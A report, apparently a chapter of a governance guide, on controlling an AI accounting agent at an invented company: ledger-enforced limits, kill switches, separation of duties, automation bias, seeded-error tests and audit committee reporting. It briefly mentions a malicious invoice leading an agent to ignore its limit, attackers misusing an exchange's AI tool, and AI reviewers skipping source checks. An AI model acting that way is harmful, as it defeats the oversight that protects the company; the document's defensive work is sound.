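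## Enforcing the limits and making human sign-off effective

Northmere's board has approved its limits and triggers, but the agent could exceed them all if they were only written in the minutes. The ledger and the payment system have to apply them before an entry or a payment takes effect. Setting up that software is fairly routine, but making sure that reviewers catch mistakes in the items held for approval is harder, because experiments show that people often miss errors in AI output.

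### From the board's sentence to a setting

Northmere's clause now allows the agent to post recurring accruals of up to $25,000 without sign-off. The ledger can't enforce that limit until someone specifies which login belongs to the agent, which entries count as recurring accruals and who approves the rest. Companies record such details in a delegation-of-authority table. Northmere's has these rows for agents.

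| Agent and action | What it may do alone | Who approves the rest | Where the limit operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accruals agent posts a recurring accrual | Up to $25,000 each, with no more than $750,000 unchecked per rule and $2.25 million overall | Financial controller or named deputy | Ledger |
| Accruals agent changes a closed period | Nothing | Financial controller | Ledger |
| Payments agent assembles a payment run | Any amount, since no money moves | Nobody | Payment system |
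| Payments agent releases a payment | Nothing | Treasurer, plus the chief financial officer above $50,000 | Bank portal |
| Any agent changes supplier bank details or its own permissions | Prohibited | An employee makes the change | Supplier records and login settings |

When the accruals agent submits a $9,000 entry for gas, the ledger asks five questions.

1. Is the agent's validation still current?
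2. Is this a kind of entry the agent may post?
3. Do this entry and any related ones stay within $25,000?
4. Do the unchecked totals stay within their limits?
5. Is the entry free of triggers?

If every answer is yes, the ledger posts the entry. Otherwise it holds the entry and sends it to the approver named in the table.

Northmere could also put the $25,000 limit in the agent's prompt, so that the agent sends larger entries for approval from the start. The ledger still has to check the amount, because the agent may misapply the instruction, or a malicious invoice may cause the agent to ignore it.

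Some accounting packages can limit a single transaction but can't keep a running total of unchecked entries. A company with such a package needs a small program between the agent and the ledger to keep that total, and someone other than the agent's builders should run it. Without that program, the company should keep requiring sign-off.

### A separate identity for each agent

The Financial Stability Board suggests in its June text that firms give each agent its own identifier and only the access its task requires, a principle known as least privilege. The same principle applies to any sub-agents the agent starts. If an agent uses an employee's login, the records no longer show whether the agent or the employee made an entry.

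Access can also vary with time and circumstances. Northmere's accruals agent needs to write to the ledger during the monthly close but could have read-only access for the rest of the month. Each login should have a named owner who removes it when the company stops using the agent.

A recent theft shows why access matters even when an AI tool works as intended. In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion in digital assets from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but the sister of North Korea's leader rejected the accusation. According to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026), the exchange found that the attackers had used one of its internal AI tools to gain further access. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert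 also pointed to the tool's role in the theft.

The attackers had also deceived people with fake job interviews, so tighter access for the AI tool might not have stopped them. A company can still check what a thief could do with each agent's login. Someone who took over Northmere's accruals agent could post false entries up to the limits but couldn't pay anyone. The limits would offer no protection if the same login could also change them.

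### Keeping preparers and approvers apart

Separation of duties means no one person can both make a transaction and approve it. Northmere applies the same rule to agents. The agent that prepares an entry can't approve it, and approval by a second agent doesn't count as sign-off.

The rule must also cover changes to the agent's settings. An accountant who can raise the agent's limit from $25,000 to $60,000 can let a $50,000 entry through without approving it. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) therefore recommends separating the power to configure the AI from the power to review its output, and requiring more than one person to approve a change. The guidance comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five accounting, finance and audit associations. COSO also warns of "threshold creep", in which a company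 gradually relaxes its settings and so automates more and more.

An agent shouldn't choose its own approver either. In one of COSO's examples, AI sends audit papers to a junior employee because somebody recorded their expertise incorrectly. At Northmere, the ledger selects the approver from the delegation table.

Separation fails if an attacker can create a fake approver. The Financial Stability Board describes a library of test scenarios for UK financial firms, which now includes one in which a criminal uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls and create staff accounts. Northmere can guard against this by comparing its list of approvers with the payroll every month.

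### Logs and a way to stop the agent

A log should let somebody reconstruct what happened without asking the agent. COSO suggests that, for high-impact processes, a company keep the prompts, outputs, model version and settings. The Financial Stability Board would also have the company record which tools and data the agent used, and its reasoning for each decision it made alone. The reasoning may help an investigator, but it is the agent's own account, so the ledger's record of what the agent posted is better evidence, provided the agent can't edit it.

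The company also needs a way to stop the agent without the agent's cooperation. Northmere's controller can disable the agent's login in the ledger, and the treasurer can do the same at the bank. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, suggests that withdrawing access to payment systems could act as a similar "kill switch" for the whole economy.

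The controller can first require human sign-off on the agent's entries again, rather than shut it down completely. The agent then keeps preparing entries while people look for the fault. She would disable its login if it seemed to be under an outsider's control.

Northmere tests the stop every quarter in a copy of the ledger. Someone starts a large batch, the controller disables the agent's login halfway through, and they count the entries that post afterwards. If the agent posts 40 entries a minute averaging $10,000 each and the stop takes five minutes to work, another $2 million of entries will reach the ledger. The test should also cover queued jobs, and it should sometimes take place when the controller is on holiday, to check that other staff have a written plan to follow, which Knight Capital's staff did not.

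### Testing the controls under Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the management of a US-listed company to publish a yearly assessment of the company's controls over financial reporting. For each important control, the company usually records what could go wrong, who owns the control, how often it operates and what evidence it leaves. Testers then check whether the control would prevent the problem if it worked as designed, and whether it worked that way throughout the year.

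Software applies the same rule every time, so testers can check an automated limit with a few cases. At Northmere, they submit one accrual of $25,000, one of $25,001 and one of $60,000 split into three parts. The ledger should post the first and hold the others. The testers then check the change records to confirm that nobody altered the limit during the year.

People are less consistent than software, so testers take a sample of approvals, often 25 or more, and look for evidence of each. A recorded name and time prove only that somebody clicked "approve", not that they looked at the bill.

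COSO deals with this problem by defining when a company relies on AI. In its example, AI matches journal entries to documents. The company is relying on the AI if a manager approves the posting using only the AI's output, but not if the manager repeats the match for all or some of the items and records the result. COSO expects a company that relies on AI to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. If an approver at Northmere never opens a bill, the agent therefore becomes part of the control, and the company has to meet that higher standard of evidence.

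COSO published the guidance on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The guidance adapts COSO's 2013 framework, which most US-listed companies use for their annual assessment, and has no legal force of its own. The accounting firm EisnerAmper predicts that external auditors will increasingly refer to it. That seems likely, though accounting firms sell help with such guidance.

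In one of COSO's examples, a reconciliation agent posts an item automatically when the agent's confidence score exceeds a tested threshold and the item breaks no policy. Changing the threshold requires approval by several people and a new sample to confirm accuracy. These are sensible precautions, but at Northmere a high confidence score never overrides a dollar limit or a trigger.

In another COSO example, a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, and the AI stopped accruing the monthly cost. The accounting team found the gap only when it compared the month's costs with what it had expected. An approver could not have caught the error, because there was no entry to approve. Northmere's ledger should therefore list the accruals expected each month and alert the controller to any that are missing.

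### How well people catch AI errors

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. People may follow wrong advice, or they may miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. For example, an approver might accept a wrong accrual or fail to notice a missing one.

The best recent evidence for work like Northmere's comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggested figures, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, of which four had errors.

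| Type of error | Share that participants caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right figure for a different year or category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the written rules for the task | 31% |

The participants had those rules at the bottom of every screen. If accountants behaved similarly, they would catch most misplaced digits but miss many correct-looking entries that broke an accounting policy.

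The experiment also tested three changes to the task. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, but this made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. But when participants had to supply the correct figure after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer. They missed more real errors but made fewer false rejections, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. This would still be a bad result in a ledger, because a false rejection takes only a few minutes to resolve, while a missed error can end up in the accounts.

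People sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they missed fewer errors. Northmere might therefore want at least one sceptic among its approvers.

These results don't give an error rate for accountants. The participants were online workers earning £1.95 for the task. They all saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of AI from the difficulty of the tables. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, while Northmere's agent might get one entry in a hundred wrong. People tend to miss more of what they're looking for when it is rare, so accountants might do worse when checking an agent that is nearly always right, even if they understand the rules better.

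Older studies found the same bias among people with relevant training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites aviation research from 1999 in which people cross-checked less when automation was present, and a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after AI showed them a wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools, but its size seems to depend on the task, the screen design and whether people are accountable for the result.

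That report also says that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later, which is hard to reconcile with Beck and colleagues' result for the first three suggestions. Three tables may be too few to form a habit. An accountant who has approved an agent's entries for six months without finding an error has had much longer to form one.

Expecting few errors can also make reviewers check less, at least when they are AI models. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which reviewers, apparently AI models, checked drafts, 30 percent of which contained a planted wrong figure. When told the true rate, the reviewers looked at the source data at least once in all 40 reviews. When told the rate was 3 percent, they did not look at the source data at all in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of cases. Reviewers corrected the error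 every time they looked at the line that exposed it. If Northmere uses a second model to check the first, it should require the second model to open the source documents every time.

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), studies of human oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks or discuss the subject in theory. A company therefore has to measure how well its own approvers perform. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, also treats human review as a control that needs validation, because heavy workloads, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it.

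### The debate over a human in the loop

In 2026, financial regulators questioned whether human approval could remain the main safeguard for AI. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board thought retaining overall accountability was more important. The Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, discussed how agents are changing finance in a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (2026). She said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic", as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters.

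Breeden's earlier position was milder. In a 2024 speech quoted by the law firm Slaughter and May, she said the Bank should think about where it might accept automated decisions and where a human should be in the loop.

Banks and insurers had made the same point. The Bank of England's (2026) summary of three meetings with regulated firms says that the use of AI agents had cast doubt on the idea of a human in the loop. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and setting boundaries on what AI systems can do. Those firms would save money if they needed fewer approvals, but they may still be right about the workload.

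Under Sound Practice 10 in the Financial Stability Board's June text, institutions choose human oversight to suit each use of AI. The text describes six common forms of oversight.

| Form | What it involves | Possible use at Northmere |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision | Releasing payments |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person intervenes periodically or when necessary | Accruals within the limits |
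| AI-in-the-loop | AI helps people monitor the work, for instance with alerts | Choosing extra entries to check |
| Human-in-command | People set the AI's boundaries and degree of autonomy | The board's clause |
| Kill switch | People can halt or restrict the AI | Disabling the agent's login |
| Contestability | People can appeal against an AI decision | A shop that Northmere refuses credit |

The Board says that for any of these to work, overseers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It also warns against rubber-stamping, in which people approve whatever the agent recommends.

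The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest, because Breeden objected to relying on approval for *all* agent actions, which the Financial Stability Board doesn't recommend either. They differ more in what they would add. The regulators in Alexander's report would hold somebody responsible for the whole process. Breeden said the Bank was considering new guardrails and a switch that could limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI caused a meltdown. The Financial Stability Board would match the form of oversight to the use and check that the overseers are effective.

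Northmere needs both an accountable executive and human approval for some actions. Making the chief financial officer responsible for the accruals process gives her a reason to keep the tests and limits working. Her accountability won't recover a payment to a fraudster, so a person should still approve anything the company can't undo. For routine accruals, a calculation of the hours involved makes Breeden's objection persuasive.

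### How many entries people can approve

The accountants can check a small accrual against one bill in about two minutes. Northmere allows six minutes for each of the 320 quarterly entries above $25,000, because the approver should open the contract or purchase order, check the period and account, and estimate what the amount should be.

320 entries × 6 minutes = 1,920 minutes, or 32 hours a quarter

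4,000 entries × 6 minutes = 24,000 minutes, or 400 hours a quarter

The 150 smaller entries that meet a trigger take longer, at ten minutes each, because somebody has to investigate why the ledger held them. They add 25 hours. The weekly checks add about 61 more if accountants spend two minutes on each of 14 entries under every rule. Northmere's arrangement therefore takes about 118 hours a quarter (32 + 25 + 61), less than a third of the 400 hours needed to sign off every entry.

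The quarterly total doesn't show how much work falls on the busiest days. Suppose 70 percent of the entries arrive in the last three working days of each month. Signing off only the large ones would take about two and a half hours on each of those days, which one controller might manage. Signing off all 4,000 would mean 311 entries a day, or 31 hours of work. A controller with three hours to spare would have about 35 seconds for each entry, enough to check that the amount looked normal but hardly anything else.

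Northmere could ask four accountants to share the work, but the benefit of the limits would then have to justify the accountants' wages. Hiring more approvers makes sense for payments, where one missed fraud could cost more than a salary, but less sense for a $300 accrual that the next bill will correct.

### Signs that sign-off is failing

Near-total approval is the best-known warning sign of ineffective sign-off, but it can also occur when the approver catches every error. If the agent gets 1 percent of entries wrong, a perfect approver will reject only about three of the 320 large entries in a quarter, so an approval rate of 99 percent is normal. The chance that none of the 320 will be wrong is 4 percent at that error rate and 38 percent at an error rate of 0.3 percent.

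Approval speed is a more useful measure. If the log records that the controller approved 40 large entries in four minutes, she averaged six seconds on each and can't have read the documents. Taking longer doesn't guarantee a good check, though. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants spent about the same time on right and wrong suggestions, and total time had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. An analysis that adjusted for other differences did find that people who took longer missed fewer errors.

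Northmere therefore also records whether the approver opened the supporting document and how many errors were found after approval. If three wrong entries turn up in the next month's bills and one person approved them all, somebody should find out what that person saw on the screen.

Rechecking approved entries is a slow way to measure how well an approver catches errors. Suppose the agent gets 1 percent of entries wrong and the approver catches 80 percent of those. Only one approved entry in 500 will be wrong, and a random sample of 60 will contain an error about one time in nine.

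### Seeded errors

A faster method is to plant errors. Each quarter, Northmere's validator adds 20 fake entries containing errors to the approval queue. The controller and her deputy know that some entries are planted but not which ones. The ledger removes each one after the decision, so none can reach the accounts even if somebody approves it. Northmere should tell its external auditor about the arrangement and keep a list of the planted entries where the approvers can't see it.

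If the approvers catch 17 of the 20, their observed catch rate is 85 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 66 percent. Even if they caught all 20, the true rate could be as low as 86 percent. Combining results from several quarters gives a better estimate.

Most of the entries the validator plants should look plausible but break a rule, such as an accrual in the wrong month or one based on a contract that has ended. If the validator planted only misplaced digits, the approvers would probably do well and everyone would feel reassured without good reason.

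Even a good set of planted errors can overstate how well approvers catch mistakes, a risk that *Counting the Bandages* also mentions. With 20 planted errors and about three real ones, nearly 7 percent of the queue is wrong instead of 1 percent, and people who know they are being tested may pay more attention. Northmere should treat the result as an upper limit on how well sign-off works on an ordinary day.

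Payments need more care, because a planted payment that went through would cause a real loss. Northmere runs that test in a copy of the payment system that has no connection to the bank.

### Helping approvers to look

An approver who sees only the agent's summary can check only whether it makes sense. Northmere's approval screen instead shows the bill, the purchase order and the last three amounts, all of which the ledger retrieves directly. For a payment, it also shows when the supplier's bank details last changed.

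The agent's explanation appears only when the approver asks for it. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce this problem when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. An explanation such as "December gas, estimated from the last three bills" is easy to check if the bills are on the same screen. A long argument about why a contract allows a different treatment is much harder to check and may persuade the approver more than it should.

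For accruals above $100,000, the approver enters a rough estimate of the amount before seeing the agent's figure. Making people decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that people rate this kind of design less favourably than one that takes little effort. A company that used it for every entry could therefore expect complaints and shortcuts, but the extra effort is reasonable for the few largest entries.

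Rejecting an entry should be at least as easy as approving it. COSO recommends attaching a reason whenever someone overrides the AI, which makes the records more useful. But Beck and colleagues' result suggests that people will reject fewer entries if each rejection creates more work. At Northmere, the approver can reject an entry with one click, and an accountant records the reason while correcting the entry. Approving takes slightly more effort because the approver has to select the document that supports the amount.

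The Financial Stability Board also suggests rewarding people for the quality of their oversight. The small bonus in the experiment had no effect, perhaps because participants were already doing their best or thought they had little chance of winning it. A controller's annual review is a much stronger incentive, but if it rewarded the number of rejections, she could reject correct entries to improve her score. It would be safer to give her enough time for approvals at month-end and count that time as part of her job.

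If the approvers still miss too many planted errors, Northmere should stop treating their sign-off as protection. The agent can go back to drafting the large entries, and an accountant can work out each amount from the documents and make the entry by hand.

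## Reporting to the audit committee and acting on breaches

Northmere's audit committee needs a short report on whether the agent stayed within its limits, how often it was wrong and what management did about any breach. The committee meets for a few hours each quarter and spends most of that time on the accounts. Northmere's testers, approvers and ledger software produce far more information about the agent than directors could use in that time.

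### What the committee has to decide

The committee doesn't run the agent, but it has four decisions to make about it each quarter.

| Decision | What the committee needs to know |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent's errors could affect the accounts under review | Value posted without sign-off, errors found by number and value, and the largest unchecked total |
| Whether the agent should keep its permission | Breaches, overdue or lapsed validations, and changes to the model, prompt or tools |
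| Whether people still catch mistakes | Overrides (entries that approvers rejected or changed), planted errors caught, and internal audit's findings |
| Whether to recommend a different limit to the board | Limit changes made or requested, and the tests behind them |

Uniqus Consultech also recommends that management report upcoming changes, such as a vendor's plan to retire a model, and AI features that vendors have switched on inside existing software. Both are worth including because they alert the committee before anything goes wrong. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC framework for banks also lists customer remediation and concentrations among the topics internal reports may cover. A concentration, such as several agents that depend on one vendor, matters to a manufacturer too.

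The chief financial officer presents Northmere's report, but she shouldn't supply all the figures, because some of them measure her own department. The validator sends the error rates and validation dates directly to the committee, and internal audit writes up its own findings. The New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees to hold periodic separate meetings with internal auditors, where directors can ask whether the report left anything out.

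### Figures that mislead on their own

A count of zero breaches is easy to misread, because the ledger may have stopped enforcing the limits. The report should give the date when somebody last tested each limit by trying to exceed it.

A validation that is current on 31 March may have lapsed for three weeks in February, so Northmere reports the number of days without a valid test and the value posted on those days. Averages can also hide problems, since an unchecked total that averages $900,000 may have reached $2.2 million during the close. If the committee is told only that 90 percent of validations are current across ten agents, it cannot tell whether the overdue one belongs to the agent that prepares the payments.

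Reports to the committee should show the number of overrides alongside the number of planted errors that approvers caught. Suppose approvers changed 12 entries last quarter and 3 this quarter. If they caught 17 of 20 planted errors in both quarters, the agent probably improved. If they caught only 9 this quarter, it is more likely that they changed fewer entries because they missed more errors.

Management should report an error rate with the sample size, the upper bound and the value of the errors. The total value posted without sign-off also needs context, because management may present an increase as a success even though it also means a faulty rule could do more damage.

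### When to report

The quarterly report should arrive with the draft accounts, before the company publishes them, so that the committee can ask for more checking or delay the results if it sees a problem. If the report arrived a month later, the committee could only ask for an explanation.

US companies may eventually be able to report results twice a year instead of every quarter, according to PwC's *Your Q1 audit committee guide* (2026). Even if that happens, Northmere should keep its quarterly report on the agent. If it reported on the agent only twice a year, the agent would post about $73.6 million without sign-off between reports.

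Some breaches can't wait for the next meeting. Northmere's chief financial officer must tell the committee's chair within one working day if any of these things happens:

- An agent releases a payment, changes a supplier's bank details or changes its own permissions.
- The agent's unchecked entries exceed $2.25 million.
- The agent posts entries for more than one working day after its validation has lapsed.
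- Errors found after posting exceed $150,000 in total, the level below which Northmere's auditor would probably call an error clearly trivial.
- Anyone suspects fraud, whatever the amount.

Other breaches go into the quarterly report. A longer list would produce so many messages that the chair might stop reading them carefully.

The board reviews the whole risk appetite statement once a year, after the annual accounts are final, because the limits depend on that year's profit. It reconsiders the prohibited uses, the loss it will tolerate and the maximum limits. It also checks whether the agent still closes the books sooner and catches errors that people miss, since those were the reasons for accepting the risk.

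### Audit committee or risk committee

An audit committee checks whether the accounts are reliable and the controls over them work, while a risk committee checks whether the company's combined risks, including fraud, outages and dependence on vendors, are within its appetite. Most large financial companies must have a risk committee, but few other companies have one.

Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Practices Report* surveyed 237 people in autumn 2024, mostly from the boards of US public companies. At financial companies, 48 percent gave oversight of company-wide risk management to the risk committee and 21 percent to the audit committee. At other companies, the figures were 8 percent and 63 percent.

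When the risk committee and the audit committee each hear only their own part of an event, both can miss part of what happened. Suppose Northmere had both committees and its AI vendor had a two-day outage at the end of a quarter. The risk committee would hear that the outage was short enough to tolerate, and the audit committee would hear that the accountants had posted the accruals by hand. But it might be that neither would hear that the accountants had skipped the weekly checks to make time for this. One committee should therefore be responsible for the whole report and send the other a copy.

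Risk Management Magazine's *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (2026) warns that an audit committee's focus on risk may lead it to neglect the strategic side of AI. Northmere's committee could restrict the agent until it saved no time, without anyone asking whether the company should still pay for it. The full board should consider that question in its annual review.

Reports to the committee can also miss AI that isn't labeled as AI. PwC's guide points out that AI inside accounting platforms may influence financial reporting even if nobody calls it an AI initiative, so the committee should ask about all software that can change the ledger.

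### What boards do now

Researchers have asked different questions about who oversees AI, so their findings look contradictory. In Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality's 2024 survey, 58 percent of respondents said the full board had primary oversight of AI governance. Another 20 percent named the audit committee, up from 14 percent a year earlier, and 10 percent named the risk committee.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026) covers the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies. Companies send these documents to shareholders before annual meetings. In them, 54 percent of the companies disclosed board-level oversight of AI. Of those, 63 percent assigned it to a committee and 37 percent to the full board, so only about a third of all the companies named a committee.

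EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) examined 80 of the Fortune 100 companies. According to Corporate Compliance Insights (2025), 40 percent gave at least one committee responsibility for AI, up from 11 percent in 2024, and the audit committee was the most common choice at 21 percent. Some of the increase may reflect fuller disclosure, since a board can oversee AI without telling shareholders.

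Henderson and Smith (2026) write in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* that most S&P 500 companies have added technology, such as AI and cybersecurity, to the remit of an existing committee, usually the audit committee. Cybersecurity probably accounts for much of this expansion, since 62 percent of respondents in the 2024 survey said their audit committee oversaw it. Henderson and Smith also found that 17 percent of S&P 500 boards now have a technology committee, up from 10 percent in 2018.

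Smaller companies seem less likely to make the board or a committee expressly responsible for overseeing AI. Deloitte's *Artificial intelligence (AI) revisited* (2025) reports 60 responses on this question, mostly from in-house lawyers and company secretaries. Neither the board nor a committee had that responsibility at 38 percent of mid-sized companies (worth $2 billion to $10 billion) and 16 percent of larger ones. The sample is small, and Northmere would probably be smaller than the companies in either group.

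Boards also heard about AI irregularly. In the same Deloitte survey, 70 percent of the larger companies put AI on the agenda as needed and only 7 percent did so quarterly. Among the mid-sized companies, the figures were 48 percent and 17 percent. By comparison, 71 percent of respondents in the 2024 audit committee survey said cybersecurity was on the committee's agenda every quarter. A more recent figure comes from Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), based on a global survey with 772 respondents. Protiviti found that organisations whose boards discussed AI regularly got higher returns from it, but this may be because companies that do well with AI have more to discuss.

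The information boards receive is a bigger concern. Of 50 companies that told Deloitte what their directors regularly received, 88 percent provided updates on AI strategy, but only 18 percent provided an inventory of the AI in use. Without an inventory, a director could hear about the company's plans for AI agents every quarter and not know that an agent already posts accounting entries.

Interest has grown since then, but few companies have finished building their oversight. Nearly 250 audit committee members answered the survey behind the *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, which Deloitte again produced with the Center for Audit Quality, and 82 percent of them described their oversight of AI governance as emerging or limited (Cohn, September 2026, *Audit committees focusing on emerging risks like AI*).

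Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI And What It Means For Audit Committees* (2026) describes a spring survey of partners at audit firms. Two-thirds said audit committees had raised the use of AI in operations or financial reporting without prompting. Only 6 percent called AI governance at their largest client advanced, and 26 percent said poor documentation of models, assumptions and decision logic was a significant control problem there.

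*AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 77 percent of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their audit plans. An assessment could be anything from a questionnaire to a full test of an agent's limits, so an audit committee should ask what its own auditors' assessments involve.

Most of what a committee needs to know to question any of this is not technical. According to International Banker's *Approving AI Is the Easy Part. Can Financial-Services Boards Challenge It?* (2026), directors have to understand which decisions AI influences, how much autonomy it has, what controls surround it and what would make a person intervene. A director who can read a set of accounts can follow a one-page report on those subjects. Directors may still worry that they know too little. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, 71 percent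 of about 600 US directors said that their board needed stronger AI skills.

The report needs to be short because meeting time is limited. Quarterly audit committee meetings averaged two hours and 28 minutes in the 2024 survey, and 40 percent of respondents thought better presentations would make meetings more effective.

### One quarter at Northmere

Northmere's report for the first quarter of 2028, an invented example, fits on one page. The agent prepared 4,150 entries and posted 3,680 of them without sign-off. The ledger held the other 470 for approval, 320 because of their size and 150 because of a trigger.

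| Item | January to March 2028 | Limit or comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Posted without sign-off | 3,680 entries, worth $36.8 million | Previous quarter: $35.9 million |
| Largest unchecked total | $1.7 million | Limit: $2.25 million |
| Errors in random sample | 2 of 300, or 0.67%, with an upper bound of 2.1% | Tolerance: 1% |
| Value of those errors | $24,000 of $3.0 million, or 0.8% | Previous quarter: 0.5% |
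| Breaches | One. The agent posted 396 entries, worth $3.96 million, while its validation was void | Previous quarter: none |
| Validation | Void from 1 to 9 February, now current until 7 August | Longest period: 180 days |
| Approvers | Changed or rejected 9 of 470 entries and caught 17 of 20 planted errors | Previous quarter: 8 of 455, and 18 of 20 |
| Changes | The vendor replaced the model on 1 February without notice | No limits changed |
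| Internal audit | The ledger failed to return the agent to sign-off. The repair passed a test in March | Open: check similar controls in the payment system by 30 June |
| Request | Raise the per-item limit from $25,000 to $40,000 | Needs board approval |

A director should ask whether the agent is within its 1 percent tolerance. Nobody knows yet. The observed error rate of 0.67 percent is below 1 percent, but an agent with a true error rate of exactly 1 percent would do this well or better about 42 percent of the time.

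The sample also mixes two versions of the model. The old version made no errors in January's 100 entries, and the new version made both errors in the 200 entries from February and March. But the new version also passed a February retest of 300 entries with no errors. If the testers defined errors the same way throughout, the new version has made 2 errors in 500 entries, which puts the upper bound on its error rate at about 1.3 percent.

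The committee can decide now how it will settle the matter once next quarter's 300 sampled entries bring the total to 800. If the new entries contain no more than one error and the model doesn't change again, the upper bound will fall just below 1 percent. If they contain two or more errors, it will stay above 1 percent, and the controller should lower the agent's limits until a larger test gives a clearer result.

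Letting the agent continue in the meantime is reasonable. Even at an error rate of 2.1 percent, average-sized errors would total about $773,000 a quarter, roughly a third of performance materiality. The board should still rewrite its tolerance, which doesn't specify whether the 1 percent applies to the observed rate or to the upper bound. It could return the agent to sign-off when the observed rate passes 1 percent and require more testing when only the upper bound does.

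The committee should also ask what the two errors were. One was an $18,000 accrual for a maintenance contract that had ended, and the other put $6,000 of freight in the wrong month. The first could easily have happened more than once. The accountants can list every contract that has ended and search the agent's entries for each supplier, rather than wait for another random sample.

The breach raises a harder question, which is why nobody noticed for nine days that the agent was still posting.

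### What to do after a breach

The overnight regression tests detected the new model on the morning of 2 February. The controller arranged a retest for 3 to 9 February and assumed that the ledger had already put the agent back under sign-off. When the validator tried to restore the agent's permission on 9 February, he found that the ledger had never withdrawn it. The agent had been posting at its average pace of about $566,000 a day for seven working days.

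Northmere's breach procedure has five steps.

1. **Stop the agent or return it to sign-off.** The controller did this by hand on 9 February, although the retest had just finished without an error, because the automatic switch was broken and the vendor could change the model again at any time.
2. **Measure the effect on the accounts.** The weekly checks had already covered 196 of the 396 entries and found no errors. Accountants checked the other 200 in just under seven hours and found two errors, worth $13,000 in total.
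3. **Correct the entries.** The accountants reversed both errors the same day, well before Northmere published its first-quarter results.
4. **Find the cause.** Northmere had upgraded its ledger in January. The upgrade removed the testing software's authority to change the agent's permission, and nobody tested the switch afterwards.
5. **Decide whether the limit or its enforcement was wrong.** The rule that a new model voids the validation was right. The software that should have enforced it had failed.

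Internal audit investigated the cause instead of the controller, because she had missed a sign of the problem. While the agent's entries required sign-off, nearly 400 extra entries should have reached her queue, but none did, and she was too busy with the annual report to notice. Northmere now tests the switch after every upgrade and has the ledger confirm each permission change to both the controller and the validator.

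The later steps are much harder if a company can't stop an agent quickly. According to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause their use of AI if its cost exceeded approved limits. Pausing AI across a company takes more work than disabling one login, but at Northmere a three-day delay would let the agent post another $1.7 million.

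Sometimes a limit no longer suits the business. Suppose Northmere opens a second plant and its freight costs double. The freight rule then reaches its $750,000 limit at every month-end, and each check finds the entries correct. Even so, the controller shouldn't raise the limit to close the breach. She should arrange more frequent checks and ask for a new limit through the usual procedure.

### When a control failure becomes a material weakness

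Uniqus Consultech asks what separates a model error from a control deviation and a misstatement. A wrong entry that the agent drafts and the controller rejects is only a model error. The 396 February entries were a control deviation, even though nearly all were correct. An error becomes a misstatement when it makes the financial statements wrong.

US rules classify deficiencies in control over financial reporting by severity. A material weakness is a deficiency, or combination of deficiencies, that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A significant deficiency is less severe but important enough to deserve the attention of the people who oversee financial reporting.

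The severity of a breach depends on what could have gone wrong as well as what did. The February errors came to $13,000, but the agent posted $3.96 million of entries without a valid test, above Northmere's accounting materiality of $3.0 million. A faulty model could have made most of those entries wrong.

Northmere had two compensating controls, which are other controls that would have caught the problem. Its accountants kept checking every rule each week, and the ledger would have stopped the agent at $2.25 million of unchecked entries. Because both controls worked throughout, the failed switch was probably not a material weakness, though it could well be a significant deficiency. If the accountants had also skipped the weekly checks, management might have had to report a material weakness even if every entry had been correct.

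Management also has to consider related failures together, as Uniqus Consultech recommends for exceptions that share a model, data source, configuration or workflow component. If the January upgrade also disabled a control in the payment system, two minor findings could amount to a serious one. Internal audit's open item should therefore have a deadline.

The certifying officers must disclose every significant deficiency and material weakness to the external auditor and the audit committee. They must also disclose any fraud, however small, that involves management or employees with a significant role in the controls. The auditor makes its own assessment and reports any significant deficiencies and material weaknesses it finds to the committee in writing. Northmere should tell the auditor about the February breach promptly, however management classifies it, because the auditor may want to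 change its tests.

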